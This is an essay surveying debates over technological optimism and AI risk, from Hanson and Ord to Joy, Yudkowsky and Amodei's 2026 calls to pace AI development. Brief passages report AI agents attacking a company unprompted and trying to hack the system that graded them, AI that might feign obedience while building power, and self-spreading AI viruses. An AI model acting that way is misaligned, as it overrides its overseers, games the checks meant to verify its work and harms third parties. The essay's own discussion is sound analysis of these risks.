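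Hanson's appeal to natural selection is the weakest part of his argument. Selection also favours men who father as many children as they can, but that gives no man a duty to do so. Much of the rest of the argument depends on his broad sense of "gene". A teacher with a thousand pupils has passed on a great deal of culture, but if her own children died, the thought that her pupils were also her descendants would not console her. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) made this complaint about Hanson's earlier book *The Age of Em*, which describes a future economy run by "ems", human minds copied into computers. The reviewer thought that he and almost everyone else would count only the biological humans of that age as their descendants, and noted that Hanson said hardly anything about them.

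The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, gives Hanson a more sympathetic reading. He reconstructs the argument like this:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, or to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. AIs are no more likely than future humans to do either.
3. So the greater fear of AIs is just prejudice in favour of one's own group.

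In support of the second step, Hanson says that companies will shape AIs to fill roughly human roles, and that laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith replies that an AI can fit into the human economy without having values like ours, and that laws protecting humans may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. One of Carlsmith's readers defended Hanson by arguing that clever people could in principle join forces against everyone else, but don't, because they have no common cause. AIs might be just as divided. If so, a united uprising is less likely, though humans could still fare badly in a conflict between rival groups of AIs.

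Carlsmith is more interested in the other half of Hanson's case, that future humans will differ from us far more than we like to think. Values have changed greatly since ancient Greece, and Hanson expects them to keep changing, mostly through competition and chance. We are glad the Greeks did not force their values on us, so perhaps we should not force ours on the future.

Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad of the process that produced their own values. If we created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the ancient Greeks, after careful thought, would be pleased with how things turned out. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, its abolition was good by Aristotle's own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning has much to do with how values change. On his account, the Greeks would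 be horrified by us however long they thought about it, and we would be horrified by our successors. Carlsmith asks why we should then want those successors.

To accept them anyway, a person would have to care more about having descendants than about what those descendants are like. Few parents feel that way. Parents may love children who grow up very different from them, but they would still try to stop a child from becoming a murderer. Hanson doesn't expect AI to murder people, because he thinks it is improving gradually and developers test it closely. Much of his calm therefore comes from a forecast about AI.

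### Ngo on who does the choosing

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks techno-optimism was right for almost all of human history and has only recently become outdated. He shares the optimists' anger about delay, citing the malaria vaccine RTS,S, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. He blames six of those years on extra precautions by the WHO after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

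He also lists what technology has made worse. Wars can now destroy whole cities, farms confine billions of animals, and laboratories can engineer pandemics. These harms would not be enough to change his mind. Wars have become rarer as countries have grown richer, cheap meat grown without animals may end factory farming, and he expects that any remedy that undermined techno-optimism would do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve.

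Ngo makes an exception for AI. He thinks technology has improved the world because free people use it to get what they value, and their billions of separate choices add up to progress no planner could have designed. This depends on humans making the choices, a condition optimists seldom mentioned because until now nobody else could make them. As AI systems take over more of the choices, the world will move towards whatever the AIs value. Ngo thinks AIs will most likely become something like wise teachers, but they might also appear to follow instructions while building up power for their own ends.

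He calls his alternative techno-humanism, a term he takes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He wants people to understand minds and values as well as they understand engines, so that they can tell whether a technology serves what they care about. For instance, he wants research on the motives of artificial minds and experiments with better ways of voting. He sees no great need to hurry, because on a cosmic scale we have plenty of time, and we could not start again if we lost control.

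A critic can object that a government that directs technology according to "human values" will in practice use the values of the people who run it. Ngo takes this worry seriously and says that centralised power tends to fall into the wrong hands. His research programme needs no central planner. But if researchers discover that a powerful AI has motives hostile to ours, their discovery protects nobody unless someone has the authority to stop the company from releasing the AI, and whoever has that authority can abuse it.

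### Nielsen on the supply of safety

Michael Nielsen, who counted civil rights among humanity's great advances, has worked on AI and wrote a book about neural networks. In the late 2010s he began to doubt whether he should have, and considered becoming an anti-AI activist. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) is his attempt to work out what he should think.

Nielsen observes that as people understand the world better, ordinary individuals and small groups can do more good and more harm. At present the harm they can do is limited. Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 but could not threaten humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for weapons that would kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks it would have a much easier time today. He asks whether civilisation can supply enough safety as this power grows.

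Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple and cheap instructions that a person with a typical education could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one, but he expects someone to find one eventually if our institutions stay as they are, because the world has surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and knew explosives well, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. It does sound absurd that two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. More recently, scientists modifying mousepox accidentally made it lethal, which raised fears that someone could do the same to smallpox.

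Nielsen says he would probably leave the problem to later generations if it weren't for superintelligence, which he expects to speed up science and so bring any such recipe closer. He therefore thinks that making an AI obedient is not enough, since one that fully obeyed Aum Shinrikyo could be as dangerous as one that nobody controlled.

Sceptics reply that they have heard no convincing account of how the catastrophe would happen. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could name the element and explain the chain reaction. Nielsen grants that it is reasonable to want such detail, but gives three reasons why it may never come. If people can already describe a route to extinction, finding it did not take a superhuman mind. A convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. Anyone who knew a workable recipe would be wise not to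 publish it. These points explain why the evidence might be missing even if the danger were real. The same points could be used to defend a false alarm, so they weaken the sceptics' objection without giving any reason to think a catastrophe more likely.

An optimist can also point out that societies have usually bought more safety as they grew richer. Airlines, for example, have a strong reason to pay for safety because they lose customers when their planes crash. A company that sells equipment for making viruses has much less reason to do so unless the law requires it. Its customers are mostly satisfied laboratories, and the people who would die in a plague may never have heard of it. In the 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, held that no general cure for such dangers existed. He put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions"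 and noted that humanity had come through similar tests before.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls bring both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

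Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. In reality, atomic bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a state can readily produce. Physicists could not have known before they did the research that there was no easier way.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no world authority can reliably stop states from harming one another. Among billions of people, there are always a few who would destroy a city even if it killed them.

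A small risk per invention may matter because it accumulates over many inventions. If each invention has a probability *p* of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving *n* inventions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a risk of one in 10,000, civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand inventions, but at one in 1,000 the chance is only about 37 per cent. The formula assumes that inventions are independent and equally risky, which real inventions are not, and nobody knows the true value of *p*.

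Bostrom sees little hope of stopping all research, so he considers what it would take to survive a black ball. Suppose bombs were easy to make and one person in a million wanted to use one. Among eight billion people, that is about 8,000 bombers. A police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80. Ordinary policing could not cope, so Bostrom describes an extreme alternative, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings for signs of a dangerous project and alert human officers. He suggests that a vulnerable world might need such a system, but he does not propose it as a policy for today, and he recognises that a tyrant could badly misuse it.

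The most serious objection is that a government could use surveillance to make its tyranny permanent. A government that could see into every room would be very hard to overthrow, and a worldwide tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe too. Surveillance makes sense only if it lowers the risk from black balls by more than it raises the risk of permanent tyranny, and nobody can estimate either effect well. Surveillance would also have to cover officials and military scientists, who have the best access to dangerous technology and are the people most able to exempt themselves.

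Beff objects that central control fails when corruption reaches the top, and that even complete surveillance would not let planners steer something as complicated as society. The corruption objection applies directly to Bostrom's scheme, but the complexity objection is weaker against it, because catching someone who is building a bomb is a much narrower task than running an economy.

Another difficulty for the urn, Nielsen suggests, is that a ball's colour may depend on when someone draws it. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first. Drawing other balls first might therefore make some black balls harmless. But Nielsen warns that there may also be "dominant" recipes for ruin, against which no defence works well, such as a self-replicating machine that is easy to make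 and hard to stop. He thinks the only protection against these may be not to develop the technology.

### Ord on the value of getting there sooner

Even if some later invention will be fatal, people might want faster progress so that they can enjoy more of its benefits first. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, shows that speeding up progress in this case may do more harm than good, even if life keeps improving until the end.

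Let *v*(*t*) be the value of life in year *t* on the path that civilisation would otherwise follow, and let *T* be the year in which humanity comes to an end. The total value of the future is then

$$\int_0^T v(t)\,dt$$

Now suppose that a burst of progress puts everything *d* years ahead of schedule, including science, the economy and morals. In year *t*, people enjoy the life that they would otherwise have reached in year *t* + *d*. If the end date stays the same, because an asteroid is on its way, say, the change in total value is

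$$\int_0^T v(t+d)\,dt-\int_0^T v(t)\,dt=\int_T^{T+d} v(t)\,dt-\int_0^d v(t)\,dt$$

People skip the next *d* years of the old path and gain *d* years at its end that they would otherwise never have reached. If life has been improving, the years they gain are better than those they skip, so progress is good.

But if humanity will end because of something that it invents, then it will reach that invention *d* years sooner as well. The future stops at *T* − *d*, and the change is

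$$\int_0^{T-d} v(t+d)\,dt-\int_0^T v(t)\,dt=-\int_0^d v(t)\,dt$$

Only the loss remains, which Ord compares to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. You reach the best songs sooner, but the rest of the album is the same, and you have missed a song.

Suppose the value of life is 100 units a year now and rises by one unit a year, so that *v*(*t*) = 100 + *t*. If humanity will end in 200 years and a burst of progress puts it ten years ahead, the years it skips are worth 1,050 units and the extra years at the end are worth 3,050.

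| Future | Humanity ends in year | Total value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 200 | 40,000 | – |
| Burst, end date fixed | 200 | 42,000 | +2,000 |
| Burst, end date ten years sooner | 190 | 38,950 | −1,050 |

The burst loses 1,050 units either way and gains 3,050 only if the date is fixed. For someone who does not know which kind of end to expect, it is therefore worthwhile on average if the probability of a fixed date is above 1,050 ÷ 3,050, or about 34 per cent. This threshold falls as life gets better. Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed date is enough, and he thinks this may be a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

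He does not conclude that progress is bad, but he objects that historians and economists have argued about *v* while hardly anyone has asked about *T*. The fall in child mortality is excellent evidence that life has been getting better, but it is not evidence about whether humanity will be ended by natural causes or by its own inventions.

Ord thinks economists have tended to miss the problem because their models often let progress continue forever. In an endless future, there is always another year to bring forward, so the loss never arrives. Many models also discount the future, giving later years less weight simply because they are later. On that assumption, faster progress could be worthwhile even if it shortened the future. Ord replies that this defends progress only as a kind of impatience, in which people today take from the last generations.

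Technology might postpone humanity's extinction, for example by deflecting asteroids. Ord would like this argument to work, but he thinks there is little natural risk left to remove. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, and the fossil record suggests that the chance of natural extinction is below one in 1,000 per century. The risks people create for themselves seem larger.

A blog post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, responds to Ord by arguing that we should bet on the futures in which faster progress helps. A species that wipes itself out probably does so early, before it has spread through space or learned to govern itself well, so its future would not have been worth much anyway. Most of the value at stake is in futures that last until some outside cause ends them, and faster progress improves those. The post also grants that slowing down is better if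 these futures are worth ten times as much but futures that end in self-destruction are fifteen times as likely.

Getting ten years ahead adds only ten years to the future, however valuable the whole future may be. Whether that justifies going faster depends on the chance that the end date is fixed, and on how good those last ten years are compared with the ten that people skip now. If a civilisation keeps growing until its sun burns out, its final decade might be thousands of times better than ours, and then even a small chance of a fixed end date would justify going faster. If life levels off at twice its present quality, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

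The post also cites an argument by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster progress might reduce the total risk. Some dangers last as long as a civilisation stays at a certain level of technology. The danger of nuclear war, for example, may last until people find a better way to keep the peace. Moving through such a stage quickly means fewer years of exposure. Richer people may also be willing to pay more for safety. This is a good reply where the danger grows with time, but a much weaker one where a single invention brings the danger, because building a fatal machine sooner does not make it safer and might make it more dangerous if people have had less time to prepare.

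Ord's formula is also relevant to Hanson and Beff, because it matters a good deal whose lives *v* counts. In a discussion of *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, Ord said that the curve should record benefits when someone actually enjoys them. He wants animal wellbeing to count in moral choices, but he was unsure whether such curves could cleanly include it. Another contributor noted that the survival of our civilisation matters less if a nonhuman one would make similarly good use of the same resources. If Hanson is right about AIs, the curve would continue after they replaced us, but it would end there if they feel nothing.

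Finally, the argument concerns a burst that advances everything together. Ord allows that speeding up only some kinds of progress could be good. But he points out that if advancing everything would be bad while advancing certain parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything, which is awkward for enthusiasts.

### Deutsch and mistakes that nobody outlives

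The physicist David Deutsch, from whom Andreessen takes the duty to be optimistic, gives a general reason to continue technological progress. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow once they know how. He concludes that any evil physics allows us to prevent persists only because we lack some knowledge. He also holds that new problems will always arise but can always be solved.

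Deutsch thinks this counts against slowing down. Nobody can predict what people will know in a century. A forecast that includes future dangers but leaves out future solutions is bound to look bleak. Dangers that nobody foresaw will arrive whatever we do, and a society that held back research to avoid the dangers it could imagine will know less when it meets the unforeseen ones. Nielsen's immune population fits this argument well, since enough medical knowledge can turn a catastrophe into a nuisance.

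A solution can exist without anyone finding it in time. Antibiotics were physically possible in 1348, when the Black Death reached much of Europe, and they would have cured many of its victims. But nobody knew how to make them, and a third or more of the population died. The survivors' descendants discovered antibiotics six centuries later. If the plague had killed everyone, antibiotics would still have been possible, but nobody would have been left to discover them.

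Deutsch holds that knowledge grows as people guess, find their errors and correct them, and he has suggested that the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes may be the basis of all morality. Extinction would destroy those means completely, so his own philosophy gives him a reason to care about it. Someone who shares his optimism can therefore treat an experiment that might kill everyone differently from one that might bankrupt a company or blow up a reactor.

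Deutsch could answer that people need not make a mistake to learn from it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleague Hans Bethe and others calculated that this was practically impossible, three years before anyone tested a bomb. The physicists solved the problem with knowledge, much as Deutsch would have hoped, but only because they had a good enough theory and used it before the test. If they had found that the air would burn, someone would still have had to call off the test.

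## Which supporters of technology have opposed advanced AI, and why?

Bill Joy doubted that scientists are good at stopping a project once it is under way. The physicists at Los Alamos began building the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one, but they continued after Germany surrendered. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) suspected that momentum kept them going, since the first test was nearly ready. He feared that his own profession would make the same mistake with intelligent machines, and that his work might be contributing to it.

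### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Joy was an unlikely critic of technology. He had written software for Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. He insisted that he was not a Luddite and wrote that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life". He did not object to golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, as long as its developers took care.

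Joy's unease began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Joy had always regarded this as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil. In a draft of Kurzweil's next book, he read a passage about people who come to depend so heavily on machines that turning them off would be suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Joy considered him a murderer but could not dismiss his reasoning.

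Joy singled out three fields: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds things out of individual atoms and molecules. He thought that by 2030 computers might be powerful enough for robots as intelligent as people. All three fields could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. He also expected that small groups would need only knowledge to do great harm with the new technologies, a danger close to what Nielsen later called a recipe for ruin.

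He first considered other ways to avoid the danger. Settling other planets would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Engineers might build a kind of immune system to destroy runaway nanomachines, but it could malfunction and attack living things. He therefore called for "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing technologies that are too dangerous, even if that required limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

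Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by an international treaty in 1972. He wanted similar inspections on a far larger scale, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even at great personal sacrifice. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

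Joy's exception covers much more than advanced AI, and his general view of technology changed somewhat. He still called growth largely a blessing, but he now wanted people to find outlets "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth", and he said progress would be bittersweet for him from then on. But he did not give up on technology. He later invested in clean energy, and a notice of one of his talks, Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, describes him as an investor in an AI company and an unpaid adviser to it.

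### Kurzweil's narrower answer

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the danger and said he had often defended him against critics who thought the machines Joy feared were impossible. But he rejected giving up whole fields of research. He asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the methods. He also thought a country that gave up a broad field would ruin its economy, and that research would continue underground, where terrorists might be the only people with the expertise.

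He also did not see how governments could stop nanotechnology, since it is not a single project. Engineers in every industry are making things smaller, for many different reasons, and that work leads to nanotechnology.

Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He was willing to forbid machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which a machine has to fetch its instructions from a secure central computer for each copy it makes, so that its operators can stop it from spreading. He concluded that he and Joy differed only on the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a category of technology people should give up.

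He quotes Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, to show how closely its benefits and dangers are connected. If strictly true, the claim would undermine his own argument, because narrow relinquishment would fail too. But a rule against machines that reproduce in the wild would hinder medicine very little, so people can sometimes separate the good parts from the bad.

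Others objected to relinquishment, however narrow. Max More, who later drafted the proactionary principle, called it "a utopian fantasy" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, and said that enforcing it would create a dystopia. Faster, Please!, the newsletter of Andreessen's interviewer James Pethokoukis, suggests that Joy's essay marks the point when American culture turned from optimism to pessimism. That is a lot to attribute to one magazine article, but the claim shows how much the essay still annoys enthusiasts.

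### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came to fear superintelligence, at first wanted to build it. In his 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled reading the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle as a boy and learning to support technological progress against people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. In *Staring into the Singularity*, which he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he urged people to bring about superintelligence as soon as they could, because about 150,000 people were dying every day. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build superintelligence.

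Like Joy, the young Yudkowsky worried about nanotechnology, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought people would soon make weapons that copied themselves, so superintelligence had to arrive first.

His plan relied on the assumption that a mind far more intelligent than ours would know better than we do what is right and act on it. He began to doubt this soon after he founded the institute. A machine might understand what people value and still have no reason to care. At first he treated this as a remote possibility that a careful designer should allow for, but over the next few years it became his main concern. He later wrote that his early plans could have killed everyone if he had been able to carry them out.

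Eliezer Yudkowsky spent most of two decades trying to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and eventually lost hope that anyone would manage it in time. When other people called for a six-month pause in 2023, he replied in *Time* magazine that a pause was far too little. He said governments should shut down advanced AI development everywhere and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

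In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They call for an international treaty under which governments would monitor powerful computer chips and stop research towards superintelligence.

They are not hostile to technology in general. They discuss nuclear reactors and space probes as examples of difficult engineering, and complain that AI developers understand their machines far less well than reactor engineers understand theirs. They also suggest an ambitious use of biology, making humans more intelligent so that someone might eventually solve the problem. Yudkowsky's opinion of reactors and medicine has hardly changed since his childhood. But his old hopes for superintelligence depended on the belief that great intelligence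 brings goodness with it, and he gave up that belief.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose urn of inventions was discussed earlier, had a similar background. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), he forcefully criticised delay in fighting ageing, which he compared to a dragon that eats thousands of people a day while everyone makes excuses for it. Yet in *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" and urged researchers to learn how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone built one.

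Bostrom reconciled these views in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that delaying technology loses enormous value because the future could contain so many happy lives, but that extinction would lose vastly more for the same reason. He has never asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence and wants people to postpone it only until they are ready. More recently he has worried that fear of AI might go too far, and he would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

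### Vitalik Buterin

Buterin, who never went through a conversion like Yudkowsky's, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to the manifesto. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin’s techno-optimism*, he called his feelings about the subject "warm, but nuanced". Like other optimists, he points to the rise in life expectancy to show why delay is harmful.

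Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how this happened. He credits human decisions rather than a techno-capital machine that would have produced the same result anyway. Solar panels became cheap because people worried about the climate, engineers worked on the problem, and governments and companies paid them to do so. With smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, people similarly caused a problem with one generation of technology, noticed it, and solved it with the next.

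This also explains why he makes an exception of AI, which he calls "fundamentally different from other tech". He describes it as a new kind of mind that might overtake ours and become "the new apex species on the planet". If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix the mistake. He also fears that governments could use AI to control their citizens with far fewer willing helpers than past dictators needed. He worries that humans might end up as pets even if a superintelligence were benevolent.

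Buterin proposed d/acc, a programme to speed up technologies that defend people without concentrating power. He did not ask governments to stop all AI research. His warning about AI follows from his belief that technology has done well because people could notice its faults and steer it.

### Jack Clark's appropriate fear

Some of the people most worried about AI build it themselves. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech published in his newsletter, Clark (2025) described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said that developers grow these systems rather than design them part by part, and do not fully understand the results.

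Clark uses "technology optimist" in an unusual sense, to mean someone who expects that people can build AI as capable as humans, perhaps soon. Yudkowsky would be an optimist in this sense, even though he expects such AI to kill us. For Königs, an optimist must also think the results are likely to be good. Clark hopes they will be, but says that success is not certain and that he is afraid.

His fear does not depend on whether AI is conscious. After the speech he explained that something in these systems produces signs of "situational awareness", such as a model appearing to recognize that someone is testing it, and that nobody can fully explain or predict what that something will do. A later issue of his newsletter, *Self-sustaining AI viruses; pacing AI progress; confusion about AI and creativity*, reported that researchers had built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break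 into computers, then runs the models on those computers to work out how to infect more. In 2000 Kurzweil had taken comfort from how well people had contained computer viruses, but the viruses he had in mind could not plan their next attack.

Clark asks for openness rather than an end to AI. According to a commentary on his speech quoted by the Japanese blogger disktnk (2025), he fears a crisis like the nuclear industry's, after which frightened governments might derail AI altogether. On that reading, he wants some caution now partly to keep people from losing the technology later.

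### Dario Amodei from 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote one of the most hopeful descriptions of what AI could do. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he predicted that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten years and defeat most diseases. He already thought people underestimated the risks too, but devoted that essay to the benefits.

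In January 2026 Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in a 19,000-word essay. Semafor reported that it warned of AI that seizes power, autocrats who use AI for repression and individuals who use it to make biological weapons, but also criticised "doomerism". His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In July, AI employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei adopted the phrase two months later.

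Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. He writes that since about the summer, AI had been helping substantially to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He argues that if each generation makes the next quicker to build, capabilities could soon grow faster than researchers can learn to understand them.

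His other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over computers across the internet. The incident itself shows only that such behaviour can occur.

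He asked for three things:

- AI companies should let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments should try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

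Amodei changed his mind about how fast companies should build advanced AI, and about whether slowing down would achieve anything, but he did not turn against advanced AI or technology in general. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still thinks AI could be the latest in a long line of "technological miracles".

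### Pacing, a pause and a ban

People who want to "slow AI" may have quite different policies in mind.

| Policy | What companies have to stop | When they may continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Moving to the next step before they have made the last one safe | After a fixed wait, or when safeguards are good enough | Amodei's proposals |
| Pause | Training systems above a certain level | After a set time, or when a regulator is ready | The open letter of 2023 |
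| Ban | Building superintelligence at all | Only if governments lift the ban | Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty |

An open letter in March 2023 asked companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on its early supporters, some of whom had built their careers on technology. Musk runs companies that make rockets and electric cars, and Wozniak designed Apple's first computers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also signed. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he says he probably would not have done so a year earlier, but that the unexpected speed of progress changed his mind.

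Kurzweil refused to sign the letter calling for a pause, giving much the same answer he had given Joy. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to apply and that anyone who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He also mentioned what AI could do for medicine, education and renewable energy, and said that narrower measures could meet the signers' concerns.

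Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time could not act by themselves or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models have enough of the relevant faults to be worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

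This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about politics. Governments could have used a pause to write laws and train inspectors, and they didn't need a dangerous model to study for that. An earlier start would have helped with a problem Amodei himself now complains about. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly".

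Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead of a pause, he asks Congress to limit the speed of AI development. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and compares this waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

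If AI could build its own successor almost overnight, a required wait of 90 days between generations would still limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, but a wait of that length would allow 26 generations a year. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. The law would make a large difference only if AI had become very fast at improving itself, which is when Amodei thinks people would need it.

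Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay, but he seems to want less than Amodei does. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not address a model that helps build its successor inside the company, or agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which were not a public product.

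A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computer operations until a federal review process is running, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026). It would also permanently outlaw superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. The numerical limit addresses Kurzweil's complaint about vagueness, but not his worry about rivals who refuse to stop. The limit is also quite low, since researchers at Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 took about twice as many operations in 2023.

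Supporters of a ban can disagree about how long it should last. In 2023, Bengio and Wozniak asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025, they signed a statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. This position falls between a pause and a permanent ban because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date.

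### Are company heads protecting their own position?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from June 2023, Andreessen used the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers to explain why the head of an AI company might ask for regulation. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen sees the sincere campaigners against AI as the Baptists, and the executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors as the bootleggers.

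After Clark's speech in 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker reports that he argued only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so established companies would write them and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

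Safety tests would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it on them, while a company with revenue of $100 million spends half. A general slowdown could also help whoever is ahead, since competitors would have less chance to overtake. The timing has added to the suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Investors might well be impressed by a company whose product is said to be powerful enough to threaten the world. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions readers who considered Amodei's essay a marketing ploy for the share sale, although he takes Amodei at his word.

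Musk's conduct shows why people are suspicious. Less than four months after he signed the letter asking others to pause, he announced his own AI company, xAI.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In November he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). Freedom Bunker adds that he called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four new frontier models since the middle of October. Anthropic could therefore lose its place through a six-week delay. But outsiders have only his word for the reason, and companies postpone products for many reasons. The embedded evaluators could eventually help,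 since they could see what the company did with the time.

Amodei is open about his commercial interest. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cynical market leader would want that, but so would a sincere one, because a careful company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a careless one. His request for rules that bind everybody is therefore weak evidence of either motive.

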